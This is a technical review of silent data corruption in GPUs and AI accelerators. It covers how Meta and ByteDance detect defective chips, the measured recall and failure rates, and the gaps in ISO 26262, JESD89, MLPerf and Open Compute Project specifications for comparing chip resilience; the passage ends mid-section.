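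Meta uses three main tools across its data centres. Fleetscanner tests machines during maintenance and covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. Ripple runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside ordinary work, which lets it cover the fleet in days. Hardware Sentinel looks for suspicious patterns in the errors that programs raise, without running tests. Meta reports that it outperforms the testing-based methods by 41 percent.

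In 2022, Meta compared the maintenance tests with Ripple on CPUs. Of the defects that at least one method found, both could find 70 percent, although Ripple needed about 15 days and the maintenance tests about six months. Another 23 percent turned up only in the maintenance tests and 7 percent only in Ripple, so the maintenance tests found 93 percent in total and Ripple found 77 percent. Hardware Sentinel's later results suggest that both methods missed many other defects.

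If a training run produces NaN values, Meta's engineers can repeat a few steps on smaller and smaller groups of machines until they isolate the bad one. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only two rounds. With 24 machines numbered 0 to 23, engineers first repeat the job on six groups of four consecutive machines. They then regroup the machines so that each group contains every sixth one. If the group with machines 12 to 15 gives a wrong result in the first round and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 does in the second, the defective machine must be number 13, the only one in both groups.

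The method assumes that one machine is defective and that it makes an error in both rounds. ByteDance used the method for only 1.23 percent of failures in 19 large training jobs, because it usually tried simpler steps first, such as replacing a machine or restarting the job.

### Checking the arithmetic during training

A system called Aegis, which Lei and colleagues built for ByteDance, checks calculations while the real training job is running. One of its methods is a checksum for matrix multiplication. Suppose matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The same sums can be calculated without the product. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these two numbers gives

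(1 × 11) + (2 × 15) = 41

(3 × 11) + (4 × 15) = 93

If a defect changes the 50 to 58, the second row of the product adds up to 101 instead of 93, so the check detects an error in that row. For large matrices, the check takes much less computation than repeating the multiplication.

Rounding can also make the sums differ, especially in BF16. Aegis therefore adds up the more precise FP32 numbers inside the GPU before they are rounded to BF16. When Lei and colleagues injected errors, the errors had to be roughly 10,000 times as large for BF16 checksums to detect them about as well as FP32 checksums did.

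The second method uses calculations that the training software does twice anyway. To save memory, the software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later in the same step. Aegis stores a short fingerprint of the first result and compares it with a fingerprint of the second. On a healthy GPU running deterministic software, the two fingerprints match exactly.

If a checksum looks suspicious, Aegis repeats part of the calculation to confirm the error, preferably while the GPU is waiting for data from other GPUs. ByteDance kept the slowdown to 0.86 percent by checking only a sample of the matrix multiplications.

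Aegis's fingerprint check compares two runs on the same GPU, so it misses any defect that produces exactly the same wrong result both times. This could partly explain why every fault that Lei and colleagues found was intermittent, since the fingerprint check detected 12 of the 18 incidents. Earlier stress tests had probably also removed many of the GPUs that always failed.

### Twenty-three defective GPUs

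Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Ten had failed offline tests based on real training workloads, and the other 13 had disrupted training jobs. The disruptions looked like software bugs. In one case, a wrong result crashed the program later, at a correct line of code. In another, engineers restarted training ten times from the same saved state, and the loss spiked in at least six runs, but not always at the same step.

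Matrix multiplication was the first operation to go wrong on only four of the 23 GPUs. On the others, the first known error was in a different operation, such as attention or normalisation. The team tested the four GPUs with matrix multiplications in six number formats (TF32 is a shortened version of FP32, and INT8 is an 8-bit integer):

| GPU | FP32 | FP64 | BF16 | FP16 | TF32 | INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
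| 1 | wrong | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | correct | correct | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | correct | wrong | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | correct | correct | wrong | wrong |

A matrix test in BF16 or FP16 alone would have passed all four GPUs. An FP32 test would have caught all of them except GPU 3.

Detection also depended on the input values. In a separate test of three defective GPUs, two made FP32 errors across the whole range of inputs, while the third made them only within certain bands of values. A test program that used only numbers outside those bands would have missed the third GPU's errors.

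Even with the right operation, format and numbers, a short test can miss a rare error. If each repetition has a probability *p* of producing an error, and the repetitions are independent, the chance of seeing at least one error in *n* repetitions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A test of fixed length mainly finds the GPUs that fail often. The rarest errors in Zheng and colleagues' study appeared about once in 100 million replays. A million replays would have a 1 percent chance of catching such a defect, and a 95 percent chance would take about 300 million. If a GPU fails once in a thousand replays, 3,000 are enough for a 95 percent chance.

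Other signals didn't help identify the defective GPUs. Their error counters, clock speeds and temperatures looked the same as those of healthy GPUs, and the number of memory errors corrected by ECC showed no connection with the silent errors.

Engineers found a quarter of the defects during burn-in before deployment, another quarter in the first two months, 10 percent within six months and the remaining 40 percent after about a year. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the GPUs had deteriorated, because error rates usually rose once the errors had started. But a GPU with a very rare error could have been defective from the start and run for a year before anyone noticed.

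### How many defective chips a test catches

A test's *recall* is the share of defective chips that it catches. Zheng and colleagues measured it for several methods:

| Method | Defective GPUs found |
|---|---|
| GPU-Burn, a stress test | 20% |
| hardware diagnostic tools | 30% |
| PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose errors | 37.5% |
| Hardware Sentinel | 17.5% |
| watching the loss and gradients | 25% |
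| replaying the original training job | 100% |

PEPPA-X, the best of the three offline tests, missed 62.5 percent of the defective GPUs. Hardware Sentinel did worst of all, although Meta, in its own data centres, had found it better than testing. A method's ranking in one fleet may not hold in another, particularly if the fleets contain different kinds of chip.

The 100 percent for replay appears to be measured against replay's own detections. The percentages fit a total of 40 GPUs, the number the replay system had identified by then, so any defective GPU it missed would also be missing from the total. When the team injected a known number of errors, the system detected 91 percent.

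In a paper at the same conference in July 2026, Lei and colleagues put the recall of NVIDIA's EUD at about 70 percent. They took this figure from Wan and colleagues, who give it in a single sentence without saying how many GPUs they tested or how they knew which were defective. In their own test, Lei and colleagues ran vendor diagnostics on eight machines that had silently corrupted data. The diagnostics caught two of them, a recall of 25 percent.

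Lei and colleagues suspect that earlier screening explains the difference, since all eight machines had passed strict stress tests before they entered the training cluster. An invented example shows how this could happen with a single diagnostic:

| GPUs tested | Defective | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| all new GPUs | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| GPUs that passed and later failed in use | 20 | 5 | 25% |

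The first screening removes the 70 GPUs with the most obvious defects. The second test includes only GPUs that the same diagnostic has already missed once, so the diagnostic's recall is bound to look worse. It still catches a few because some errors are intermittent and some defects get worse.

The figures of 70 percent and less than 40 percent can both be right because they come from different sets of GPUs and partly from different tests. The recall of 25 percent is very uncertain because it is based on only two catches out of eight, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 65 percent.

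Test results can also depend on when a chip is tested. One of ByteDance's GPUs failed a diagnostic because of a memory fault, then passed every offline test after a reboot. A month later it corrupted data again, and the diagnostic found the same fault. A study that tested this GPU just after the reboot would have recorded it as a faulty chip that the tests missed.

To compare two recall figures, a reader would need to know how many defective GPUs each study tested, their model and age, how the researchers had found them, and whether they had already passed the same test. The reader would also need to know which version of the test each study used and how long it ran. It would help to know how many healthy GPUs the test rejected, because a test that rejected every GPU would have a recall of 100 percent. Wan and colleagues mention that false alarms from EUD led ByteDance to remove healthy machines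 from training, but they don't say how many.

### From incidents to failure rates

Aegis monitored 35 million GPU-hours of training and found 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 GPUs. That is about 510 failures per billion GPU-hours (FIT). At this rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have an incident about every 20 hours.

Meta's best-known count comes from training its language model Llama 3 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs and attributes six of them to silent data corruption. Six interruptions in about 20.7 million GPU-hours (54 × 24 × 16,000) is a rate of about 290 FIT, or failures per billion hours.

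Meta's GPUs seem to have done much better than ByteDance's, but Meta counted corruption only if it interrupted the job. Only three of the 18 incidents ByteDance counted caused a visible training failure. Aegis found the other 15 while training seemed to be going normally. The next table shows how much the rate depends on what counts as an event. The ranges cover only chance variation, assuming the events are independent.

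| What counts | Events | FIT | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, every incident | 18 | 510 | 300–810 |
| ByteDance, each faulty GPU once | 13 | 370 | 200–640 |
| ByteDance, visible failures | 3 | 86 | 20–250 |
| Meta, interruptions | 6 | 290 | 110–630 |

The data don't show that either fleet is more reliable. ByteDance's rate is less than a third of Meta's when visible failures are compared with interruptions, but the ranges overlap in this comparison too.

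Meta's count of six cases also depends on how its engineers classified each interruption. The Llama 3 paper describes silent corruption only as a suspected hardware problem, and it lists another 148 interruptions simply as "faulty GPU". If a tenth of those had involved silent corruption, the count would have been about 21 and the rate about 1,000 FIT.

Even within ByteDance's fleet, the rate changed over time. Aegis found 13 incidents in the first half of its deployment and five in the second. If the halves had equal GPU-hours, the rate fell from about 740 to 290 FIT, which happens to match Meta's. Lei and colleagues attribute the fall to the removal of faulty GPUs. This is plausible, but if the rate had stayed the same, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about one time in ten. A company that screens its GPUs strictly before training could get a similarly low rate from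 the same batch of chips.

The two companies may also have used different GPUs. Meta trained Llama 3 on NVIDIA H100s, while Lei and colleagues don't name the GPU model they used. The training software and monitoring differed too, so even data on many more incidents wouldn't be enough to tell which GPU design was better.

Meta's overview of hardware faults reports about one silent-corruption fault per thousand devices, compared with a historical figure of one per million for bit flips caused by radiation. Google's estimate of 1,000 corrupting chips per million is the same rate, which makes the order of magnitude more believable. However, Google's figures for 11 types of computing platform ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million, and the newer platforms had spent less time in use. Mitra and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds, because further tests might find more defective chips.

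Meta doesn't give the period over which it counted one fault per thousand devices, so the figure can't be compared with the rate from Llama 3. If each fault is a single event, one per thousand devices is about 114 FIT over one year of continuous use, or about 23 FIT over five years.

A defective chip can also make many errors. Mitra and colleagues added checks to training jobs on accelerators they knew were defective and found a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days. If one chip in a thousand were defective and every defective chip had this median rate, the fleet would average 916 FIT. The true average could be much higher, because a few chips that fail constantly raise an average far more than a median. An operator who removes each defective chip after its first error would record a much lower rate than one who leaves it running.

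### The case for controlled test experiments

An operator knows about a defective chip only after a test or incident has exposed it. Mitra and colleagues report that new detections at Google sometimes declined, which made the tests seem comprehensive, but further testing then found many more defective chips. The number of incidents at ByteDance might also have fallen because defects were being missed. However, Lei and colleagues looked for missed defects by periodically repeating training jobs and investigating unexpected failures, and found only one more faulty GPU. Its error was in a part of the model that Aegis didn't check.

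Manufacturers can't always find the defects in chips that customers send back. Google returns fewer than 10 percent of its defective chips for detailed analysis and picks the ones that look most informative, so they aren't a random sample. In 36 percent of these cases, the manufacturer found nothing wrong. Manufacturers often can't run a customer's full workload, so they repeat their own tests, which the chip had already passed. Another 29 percent of the returned chips failed tests they had once passed, which suggests that they had deteriorated in use. In 18 percent of cases, the manufacturer developed a new test that could catch similar defects.

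Published industrial experiments have often made tests look better than they are, according to Mitra and colleagues. The experimenters usually identified defective chips using other tests that were not thorough themselves. Suppose a batch contains 100 defective chips and the reference test finds only 50. A new test that catches 45 of those 50 appears to have a recall of 90 percent, but if it catches none of the other 50, its true recall is 45 percent. The experiments also covered few combinations of voltage, temperature and clock speed, and the experimenters couldn't always tell whether a test caught a defect because it was well designed for it or by luck.

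Mitra and colleagues therefore call for new, carefully planned experiments modelled on two academic projects, Murphy and ELF, which used chips designed only for testing. Because the circuits were small, researchers could try every possible input under many operating conditions and accurately determine which chips were defective. They could then measure what share of the defective chips each ordinary test caught.

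Exhaustive testing works only on small circuits. A circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible input pairs, which a chip can test in a fraction of a second. For two 32-bit numbers, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs, and testing a billion of them per second would take 585 years. Delay faults make this harder, because an error may depend on the previous pair as well as the current one. Even the 8-bit multiplier has about 4.3 billion possible sequences of two pairs.

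A reliable recall figure would let operators estimate how many defective GPUs they have. If a test catches 50 percent of defective GPUs and finds 13, there are probably about 26. But Mitra and colleagues acknowledge that the academic experiments produced relatively few defective chips and used simpler circuits than commercial products. The researchers also had limited access to detailed circuit layouts. A test's recall on small experimental chips might therefore be very different from its recall on GPUs with billions of transistors.

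## Which standards exist and what they leave out

Several standards and laws deal with hardware faults, but each covers only part of a fault-tolerance evaluation. Car makers have a numerical limit on dangerous failures, radiation laboratories have a common test procedure, and data-centre operators have a specification for injecting errors into GPUs. Two chip vendors could follow the same standard and still produce results that a buyer can't compare.

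### The 10 FIT target for cars

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles. Engineers start by writing *safety goals*, such as "the car must not brake without a reason". They give each goal an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D is the strictest. In Part 5, which covers hardware, ISO (2018) asks for two ratios that show how well a design copes with random hardware failures, and for evidence that the remaining risk is low enough. A support page from a chipmaker, Infineon's *AURIX™ MCU*, lists the usual targets:

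| | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| Random hardware failures | under 100 FIT | under 100 FIT | under 10 FIT |

The single-point fault metric is the share of the failure rate that comes from faults that can't violate a safety goal on their own, either because they are harmless or because a protective mechanism controls them. The latent fault metric concerns faults that have no effect until a second fault occurs. For example, a broken error detector has no effect until there is an error it should have detected.

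A chip can pass the first test, the single-point fault metric, and still fail the third, which limits the rate of failures that could violate a safety goal. Suppose its safety-related parts have a total failure rate of 5,000 FIT (failures per billion hours), and 40 FIT of that could violate a safety goal directly. The single-point fault metric is 99.2 percent, which is high enough for ASIL D, but 40 FIT is four times the ASIL D limit of 10 FIT.

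The values in the table are defaults. Infineon describes them as a "possible source" for deriving a target, so a company can justify a different target. At ASIL B, ISO recommends, but does not require, deriving separate values for the individual hardware elements.

The 10 FIT limit applies to violations of a safety goal by a whole vehicle system, such as automatic emergency braking, so the sensors, power supplies, processors and wiring must share it. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the example of a control unit that uses 3 FIT, which leaves 7 for everything else. Companies that develop a system together can divide the limit among themselves, so the same accelerator could have a target of 3 FIT in one car and 1 FIT in another.

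Researchers often apply the whole limit to the chip. Li and colleagues describe it as a cap of 10 FIT on soft errors, meaning temporary bit errors, in the chip that runs the neural network. The study of Arm's Ethos-U55 also started from 10 FIT for the whole chip. This reading is too generous in that the chip has to share the limit with the rest of the system and with other kinds of random failure, but too strict in that a wrong answer from the network doesn't always violate a safety goal.

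A camera might take 30 pictures a second and feed software that brakes if it detects a pedestrian in at least three of the last five. A bit flip that hides the pedestrian in one picture has no effect on the braking, but a stuck bit that hides the pedestrian in every picture could be fatal. An accelerator with 20 FIT of wrong classifications might therefore be safe enough for ASIL D, while one with 5 FIT might not be.

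The limit also applies to an average. *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018) explains that the standard's second edition promotes the average probability of failure per hour over the system's operational lifetime. If a system had 2 FIT in the first half of its life and 16 FIT in the second, its average would be about 9 FIT and it would pass, although it would exceed the 10 FIT limit for half its life.

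Some companies never calculate the number. ISO allows an alternative method that examines each possible cause of a violation separately instead of adding them up. Infineon uses the total, but a competitor could comply with the standard using the other method and have no total to compare with Infineon's.

The ISO standard also leaves much of the fault model to the evaluator. For instance, it requires protection against temporary faults only where they are "shown to be relevant", which can depend on the chip's technology. It includes no reference neural network or common set of road scenes. It also excludes the system's normal performance, so a network that overlooks pedestrians on fault-free hardware is outside its scope.

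The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still in force, but ISO is revising it. The comment period for a working draft of the new Part 1 closed in March 2026, and Part 7 reached the same stage. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the third edition would appear in 2027 and include updates for artificial intelligence.

### Rules for AI in safety-critical products

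ISO published a companion document for cars, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. It covers unsafe behaviour caused by a neural network's inaccuracy, mistakes in its development and random hardware errors. It is broader than ISO 26262 and lets engineers consider a faulty multiplier and a badly trained network in the same safety argument. But that argument is about one system in one vehicle, and the document doesn't provide a common list of faults or a score for ranking accelerators.

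Other industries have ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It describes risks and methods for three situations: AI that performs a safety function, conventional safety functions that keep AI-controlled equipment safe, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. Nemko, a testing and certification company, points out that this technical report provides guidance rather than requirements.

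A more formal successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. The comment period for a draft of its third part, on examples of application, ended in April 2026.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law, but it is less specific about hardware. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults within the system or its surroundings. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, such as backup systems. The article sets no failure rate and no way to measure resilience, but it requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

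Providers of high-risk AI systems also have to state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but Article 15 doesn't require them to state how far accuracy falls when the hardware is faulty. A provider that bought the accelerator from another company can test the finished product but usually can't inspect the chip's circuits. Cars mostly come under separate EU vehicle rules, so Article 15 doesn't fill the gaps in ISO 26262.

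### A common procedure for radiation

JESD89, from the semiconductor industry body JEDEC, comes closest to a shared measurement. It specifies how laboratories should measure and report errors caused by natural radiation at ground level. Its 2021 revision, JESD89B, covers testing with particle beams and radioactive sources, as well as long tests of many chips under natural radiation.

A beam test takes hours instead of years, so the laboratory has to convert its result. It multiplies the cross-section, the first part of the formula below, by the natural neutron flux. The usual reference is New York City at sea level, with about 13 high-energy neutrons per square centimetre per hour:

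FIT = (errors ÷ neutrons per cm²) × 13 × 10⁹

If a chip makes 26 errors while 100 billion neutrons pass through each square centimetre, its error rate is about 3.4 FIT. Two laboratories that follow the procedure should get similar results for the same memory chip, because what counts as a memory error is fairly clear.

The formula also works for an accelerator, but the number of errors depends on what the laboratory counts as an error, as with the 39 "bird" labels in the proton test. The laboratory also has to choose the network, the number format and the pictures. JESD89 therefore standardises the radiation but leaves most of the rest of the test to the evaluator, and it doesn't cover manufacturing defects or wear.

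### Benchmarks for speed and for dependability

MLPerf standardises the tasks and accuracy targets, which JESD89 leaves open. Its main training score is the time a system takes to reach the target accuracy, and its main inference scores measure how many requests a system can handle and how quickly. These scores don't measure resilience, and the accuracy requirement is a very weak test of it.

The image-classification test, for example, has used 50,000 pictures to check accuracy. If a fault made a chip misclassify one picture in a million, it would cause an average of 0.05 errors per check. The check would almost always show no errors from the fault, but a service handling a billion requests a day on such chips would give 1,000 wrong answers a day.

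MLPerf's training runs are also too short for silent corruption to show up often. At the 510 FIT that ByteDance measured, a one-hour run on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about once in 200 attempts. MLPerf also discards the fastest and slowest of several training runs and averages the rest, so a run slowed by a fault would probably not count. Discarding those runs is sensible in a speed test, where one unlucky run shouldn't decide the result.

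Researchers have added faults to a speed benchmark before. DBench, a European research project in the early 2000s, developed *dependability benchmarks* for ordinary computer systems. Its database benchmark used the workload of TPC-C, a well-known commercial speed test, and added a *faultload*, a fixed list of faults to introduce during the run. It measured how many transactions per minute the system still completed, how many errors appeared in the data, and how much of the time the service was available.

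Many of the faults were mistakes by administrators, such as deleting a table or shutting down the database at the wrong moment. This made databases much easier to compare, because every database has tables and can be shut down. Accelerators don't share a set of parts that would make comparing them as easy.

A 2008 book brought DBench's methods to a wider audience, but TPC-C continued to rank systems by speed and price. DBench showed that a benchmark can include faults, though it didn't get vendors to publish the results. Bolchini and colleagues' suite for neural networks has revived part of the idea, but only in software.

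### The Open Compute Project

Most of the industry's joint work on silent data corruption (SDC) happens in the Open Compute Project (OCP), which Facebook, Intel and Rackspace founded in 2011 to share data-centre designs. Parthasarathy (2024) announced in *Computing’s Hidden Menace* that AMD, Arm, Google, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA had formed a group on SDC. The group includes rival chip designers and some of their largest customers.

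The group invited universities to propose research on four subjects. Three were about detecting or correcting errors. The fourth included assessing how susceptible a chip is before and after manufacture, which is close to design evaluation. According to the Open Compute Project's *OCP's Server Resilience Initiative*, 19 proposals arrived and six received money:

- Adit Singh at Auburn University, on transistors with extreme properties that factory tests miss
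- Krishnendu Chakrabarty at Arizona State University, on models of faults and the automatic creation of tests
- Rashmi Vinayak at Carnegie Mellon University, on software that detects and corrects errors
- Caroline Trippel at Stanford and Baris Kasikci at the University of Washington, on tests that use knowledge of particular defects
- Yanjing Li at the University of Chicago, on diagnosing failures in AI accelerators
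- Dimitris Gizopoulos at the University of Athens, on fast test programs for CPUs, GPUs and AI accelerators

Li helped to develop FIdelity, and Gizopoulos worked on the comparisons of AVF and SVF, so the companies were funding people who knew how much an evaluation's results depend on its method. But the six projects mainly aim to find, explain and correct errors rather than compare vendors' designs.

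OCP also announced a talk on a Server Resilience Specification 1.0. In 2025, experts from NVIDIA, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies published a white paper through OCP, *Silent Data Corruption in AI*. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Ensuring AI Reliability*, the white paper's list of causes includes smaller transistors, lower safety margins for voltage and timing, electrical noise and wear. Several of these can combine when a chip is hot and busy. The white paper treats silent data corruption (SDC) as an unsolved problem and has a section of open research questions.

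The summary comes from proteanTecs, a company that sells a possible solution. Its circuits sit inside a chip and measure how close signals come to arriving too late. Software turns the measurements into a "Health Index", which should fall before errors begin. This could help an operator replace an ageing chip in time. The index could be used to compare vendors only if their chips all contained such circuits and calculated it in the same way. Even then, it would provide little information about what an error does to a neural network.

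OCP has limited power to impose a common test. It gives companies a place to reach agreement before standardisation but doesn't issue formal standards, a representative explained in Futuriom's *AI Changed the Datacenter Rules, as Seen at OCP Summit* (2025). Some major companies are also less involved than others. Chen and Chen report in *Arm, AMD, and Nvidia join OCP board as AWS remains absent* that the three chip designers took seats on OCP's board in October 2025. Amazon's cloud division, which designs its own AI accelerators, did not have a seat.

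### The same error command for every GPU

OCP has also produced a specification for accelerators, *OCP GPU & Accelerator RAS Requirements*, where RAS stands for reliability, availability and serviceability. Version 0.5, by Bhimanadhuni, Maddukuri and colleagues at Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA, describes how operators should be able to inject errors into any vendor's GPU and read the resulting reports.

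The commands use Redfish, a common interface for managing servers. An operator could tell a GPU to produce an uncorrectable memory error at a given address. The GPU's error count should then go up, and in some cases the server should log the error. The operator can check whether the software identifies the faulty part and limits the damage. The command is the same for every vendor, even if their memory circuits differ.

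Version 0.5 gives detailed commands for memory errors and for 16 types of error on PCIe, the connection between a GPU and the rest of the server. Vendors can add others. This solves a problem for operators, who previously had to adapt their systems to each supplier's methods.

The specification covers errors that the hardware can report. Its list of operators' problems includes silent data corruption (SDC), but with the comment "Undetectable, need out-of-band periodic tests". It has no command for injecting a silent error, such as making a multiplier return 43 instead of 42. It also excludes diagnostic and factory tests.

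A GPU passes if it raises the right alarm and the server handles it properly. The test doesn't measure how often such errors occur naturally or what share of all errors the GPU would detect. Two GPUs that report every injected memory error correctly would both pass, even if one had ten times as many natural memory errors as the other.

The common format for error reports could be more useful than the injection commands for comparing chips. If all vendors reported detected errors in the same way, an operator with two kinds of GPU could count errors on both by the same rules. That would make rates of detected unrecoverable errors (DUEs) easier to compare, though a GPU that failed to detect or report its errors would appear to do best.

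These limits apply to version 0.5, and OCP has since released later versions. OCP's work has also extended to data-centre CPUs, for which AMD, Google and Microsoft wrote reliability and debugging requirements. PR Newswire listed these requirements among OCP's recent contributions in October 2025.

### Why vendors don't publish a score

Bhimanadhuni and colleagues' reason for standardising error reports is that collecting this information is "table stakes" for operators, meaning that they all need it but can't use it to stand out from their competitors. A common format therefore benefits all of them without taking away anyone's advantage. A resilience score would be different, because its purpose would be to show that one product is better than another.

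A vendor that publishes an error rate when there is no common test could easily lose sales. Suppose vendor A tests its GPU thoroughly and finds a silent error rate of 400 FIT. Vendor B's GPU has a true rate of 600 FIT, but B has tested it only briefly and measured 100. If both publish, B's GPU appears four times as reliable. If only A publishes, buyers see known errors in A's GPU and none in B's. Unless customers insist on a common test, A may do best to keep the result private and use it to improve its next chip.

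The largest customers have less need to insist on a standard, because they can collect their own data. Rabinovitsj's *Resilient AI*, a presentation from Meta, proposed giving every server a reliability score based on its repairs, manufacturing batch and sensor readings. In its example, servers scoring 0.5 and 0.8 went to large training jobs, while one scoring 0.2 got smaller jobs. A company with such records could compare its suppliers quite well, but a university, a small cloud provider or a new chipmaker with no fleet to learn from could not.

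Bhimanadhuni and colleagues call the way GPUs handle faults "opaque" even to large operators. When a GPU fails, an operator may not know which information to collect, or may replace the wrong part. Reports of some serious errors reach only the customer renting the machine. In the same presentation, Rabinovitsj called for open standards to make diagnostic tools more consistent, including tools for detecting silent errors.

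Companies publish research but often omit details needed for comparison, such as the GPU models in the NVIDIA and ByteDance studies. Li and colleagues write that their work on protecting the most sensitive storage cells has influenced commercial products, but that the details are confidential. Tung and colleagues note that studies of SDC in GPUs remain scarce, although researchers have examined detected errors in a large GPU cluster.

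A public forum can't easily fill these gaps. The Open Compute Project's *Hardware Management/Server Component Resilience* page tells members of the SDC group not to submit confidential information, because OCP publishes all proposals, presentations and minutes. This openness protects smaller companies from private deals between large ones, but it also keeps members from using the group to pool confidential failure rates.

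Vendors have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A chip's detailed circuit design is among its maker's most valuable property, and competitors could learn a lot from it. Failure rates can reveal problems with a manufacturing process or a supplier. Published rates can also mislead if they come from a fleet with unusually demanding work or poor cooling, because readers may blame the chip's design for all the failures.

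Anyone who can inject errors into a GPU can disrupt other people's work on it, so production GPUs need a lock on error injection. Under the OCP specification, an operator who wants to unlock a GPU requests a code from it and sends the code to the vendor. The vendor signs the code and returns a file that works only on that GPU. To lock the GPU again, the operator has to reinstall the GPU's normal software. This is a reasonable precaution, but it lets the vendor control who can test a production GPU this way. An independent laboratory would need the vendor's cooperation for every unit.

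Outside laboratories might do the work instead, but the cost discourages them. They would have to repeat long simulations or beam tests for each new chip, and some of them after major software changes. The vendor might be selling the next generation by the time they finished.

Suppliers can share results while keeping their circuits secret. In the ISO 26262 example, the control unit came with a figure of 3 FIT, which the buyer could use without seeing the circuit design. The supplier didn't know which safety goals the unit would serve, so the figure included faults that might be harmless. A second supplier who left those faults out could quote a lower figure for the same unit.

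## What a common evaluation framework would have to specify

Two suppliers can quote comparable failure rates only if they agree on what goes into the figures. *A Dependability Benchmark for OLTP Application Environments* (Vieira and Madeira, 2003) divides a dependability benchmark into the workload, the faults, the measures, the rules for a run and the experimental setup. In the paper's own benchmark, the DBench test for databases, the faults were the hardest of these to carry over from one system to another. Vieira and Madeira also note that researchers can only propose a benchmark, and that it becomes a standard when the industry and its customers accept it.

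A framework for accelerators needs the same components in more detail. It would have to specify the faults, the level at which they are injected, the network, the software, what counts as a failure, the sample size, the state of the chip's protection and the units of the result.

### The faults and the level of injection

An evaluator has to state which causes of faults the test covers, which parts of the chip they can strike, what share goes to each part and how often they occur. The shares can change the result even for a single chip. For *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi and colleagues sampled faults from each unit of an H100 in proportion to its silicon area, while Tung and colleagues sampled uniformly from the possible fault locations in a GPU's logic. Suppose one unit takes up 30 percent of the area but contains only 10 percent of the locations. If half the faults in that unit do harm, and a tenth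 of the faults elsewhere, sampling by area gives a harmful share of

(0.3 × 50%) + (0.7 × 10%) = 22%

and sampling by location gives

(0.1 × 50%) + (0.9 × 10%) = 14%

At a minimum, two evaluations have to cover the same causes of faults and use the same sampling rule. The vendor would have to supply the areas or locations. Evaluations should report radiation and manufacturing defects separately, because a beam test can measure how often radiation disturbs a chip, but only the operators of large fleets can count defects. Tyagi and colleagues had no direct measurements of how often a defect corrupts a training step, so they tried a range of rates based on earlier reliability reports.

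Both evaluations also have to inject faults at the same level, or show that a higher-level tool gives the same results as a lower-level one. *MRFI* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares its open-source tool, which changes numbers in a PyTorch network, with a detailed simulator of a systolic array running the image classifier VGG-16. With both tools, flips in the high exponent bits caused most of the wrong answers, and accuracy fell in a similar way as the number of flips rose. The paper attributes the remaining differences mainly to data flow and compilation, which its tool ignores. But chips differ in these respects, so similar trends on one design are not enough to justify using the tool to compare two.

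A better minimum would be to inject the same few thousand faults into the software tool and a register-transfer level (RTL) simulation of each chip, and to publish the difference between the two failure rates. Only the vendor could do this for a commercial chip.

### The network and the software

To make two evaluations comparable, a common framework would have to specify the same weights, number format, inputs and batch size for both. Bolchini and colleagues already publish trained networks with their training recipes and fault lists. A hardware framework could build on their suite by adding language models and shorter number formats. A university group or the organisation behind MLPerf could maintain the collection.

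The workload's size relative to the chip matters too. When Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested matrix multiplication in a neutron beam, they used 2,048 by 2,048 matrices on the older K40 GPU and 16,384 by 16,384 matrices on the V100. They wanted to fill each GPU, because a smaller matrix leaves parts of the chip idle and lowers the failure rate. If two chips run the same small network, the larger one may look better only because more of it is idle. A framework could require one workload of fixed size and one that fills the chip.

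For training, the settings matter as much as the model. Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025), in *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, trained language models on 12 defective machines from a cloud provider. The learning rate sets the size of each correction to the weights. At a rate of 0.0005, no machine's final loss was more than 0.5 percent above a healthy machine's. At 0.005, the paper counts five machines as worse, and training on one diverged. But when training at the higher rate started from a model that a healthy machine had trained for 2,000 steps, the worst loss was only 0.05 percent above normal. An evaluator could make the same defects look harmless or serious by choosing the learning rate and the starting point.

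Chips with different instruction sets cannot run identical software. Each evaluation would therefore need, at minimum, a complete record of the software framework, compiler, libraries, driver and settings, so that others can repeat the test, and a fault-free reference run (a "golden run") for each chip. The vendor can supply both, and would have to repeat the evaluation after a major software update.

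### Failures, samples and units

A common framework could include several criteria of failure, because an evaluator can count changed scores, changed top answers, detected errors, crashes and hangs in the same experiment and publish all the counts. For training, the threshold for failure should come from the variation between fault-free runs, as in *LLM-PRISM*, where it was 1 percent of perplexity. Pei and colleagues used 0.5 percent of the loss. The two thresholds are close, since at a loss of 2.67, a 0.5 percent rise in loss increases perplexity by about 1.3 percent.

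For rare failures, the precision of a rate depends mainly on the number of failures observed. The 95 percent margin, as a share of the rate, is about

1.96 ÷ √(number of failures)

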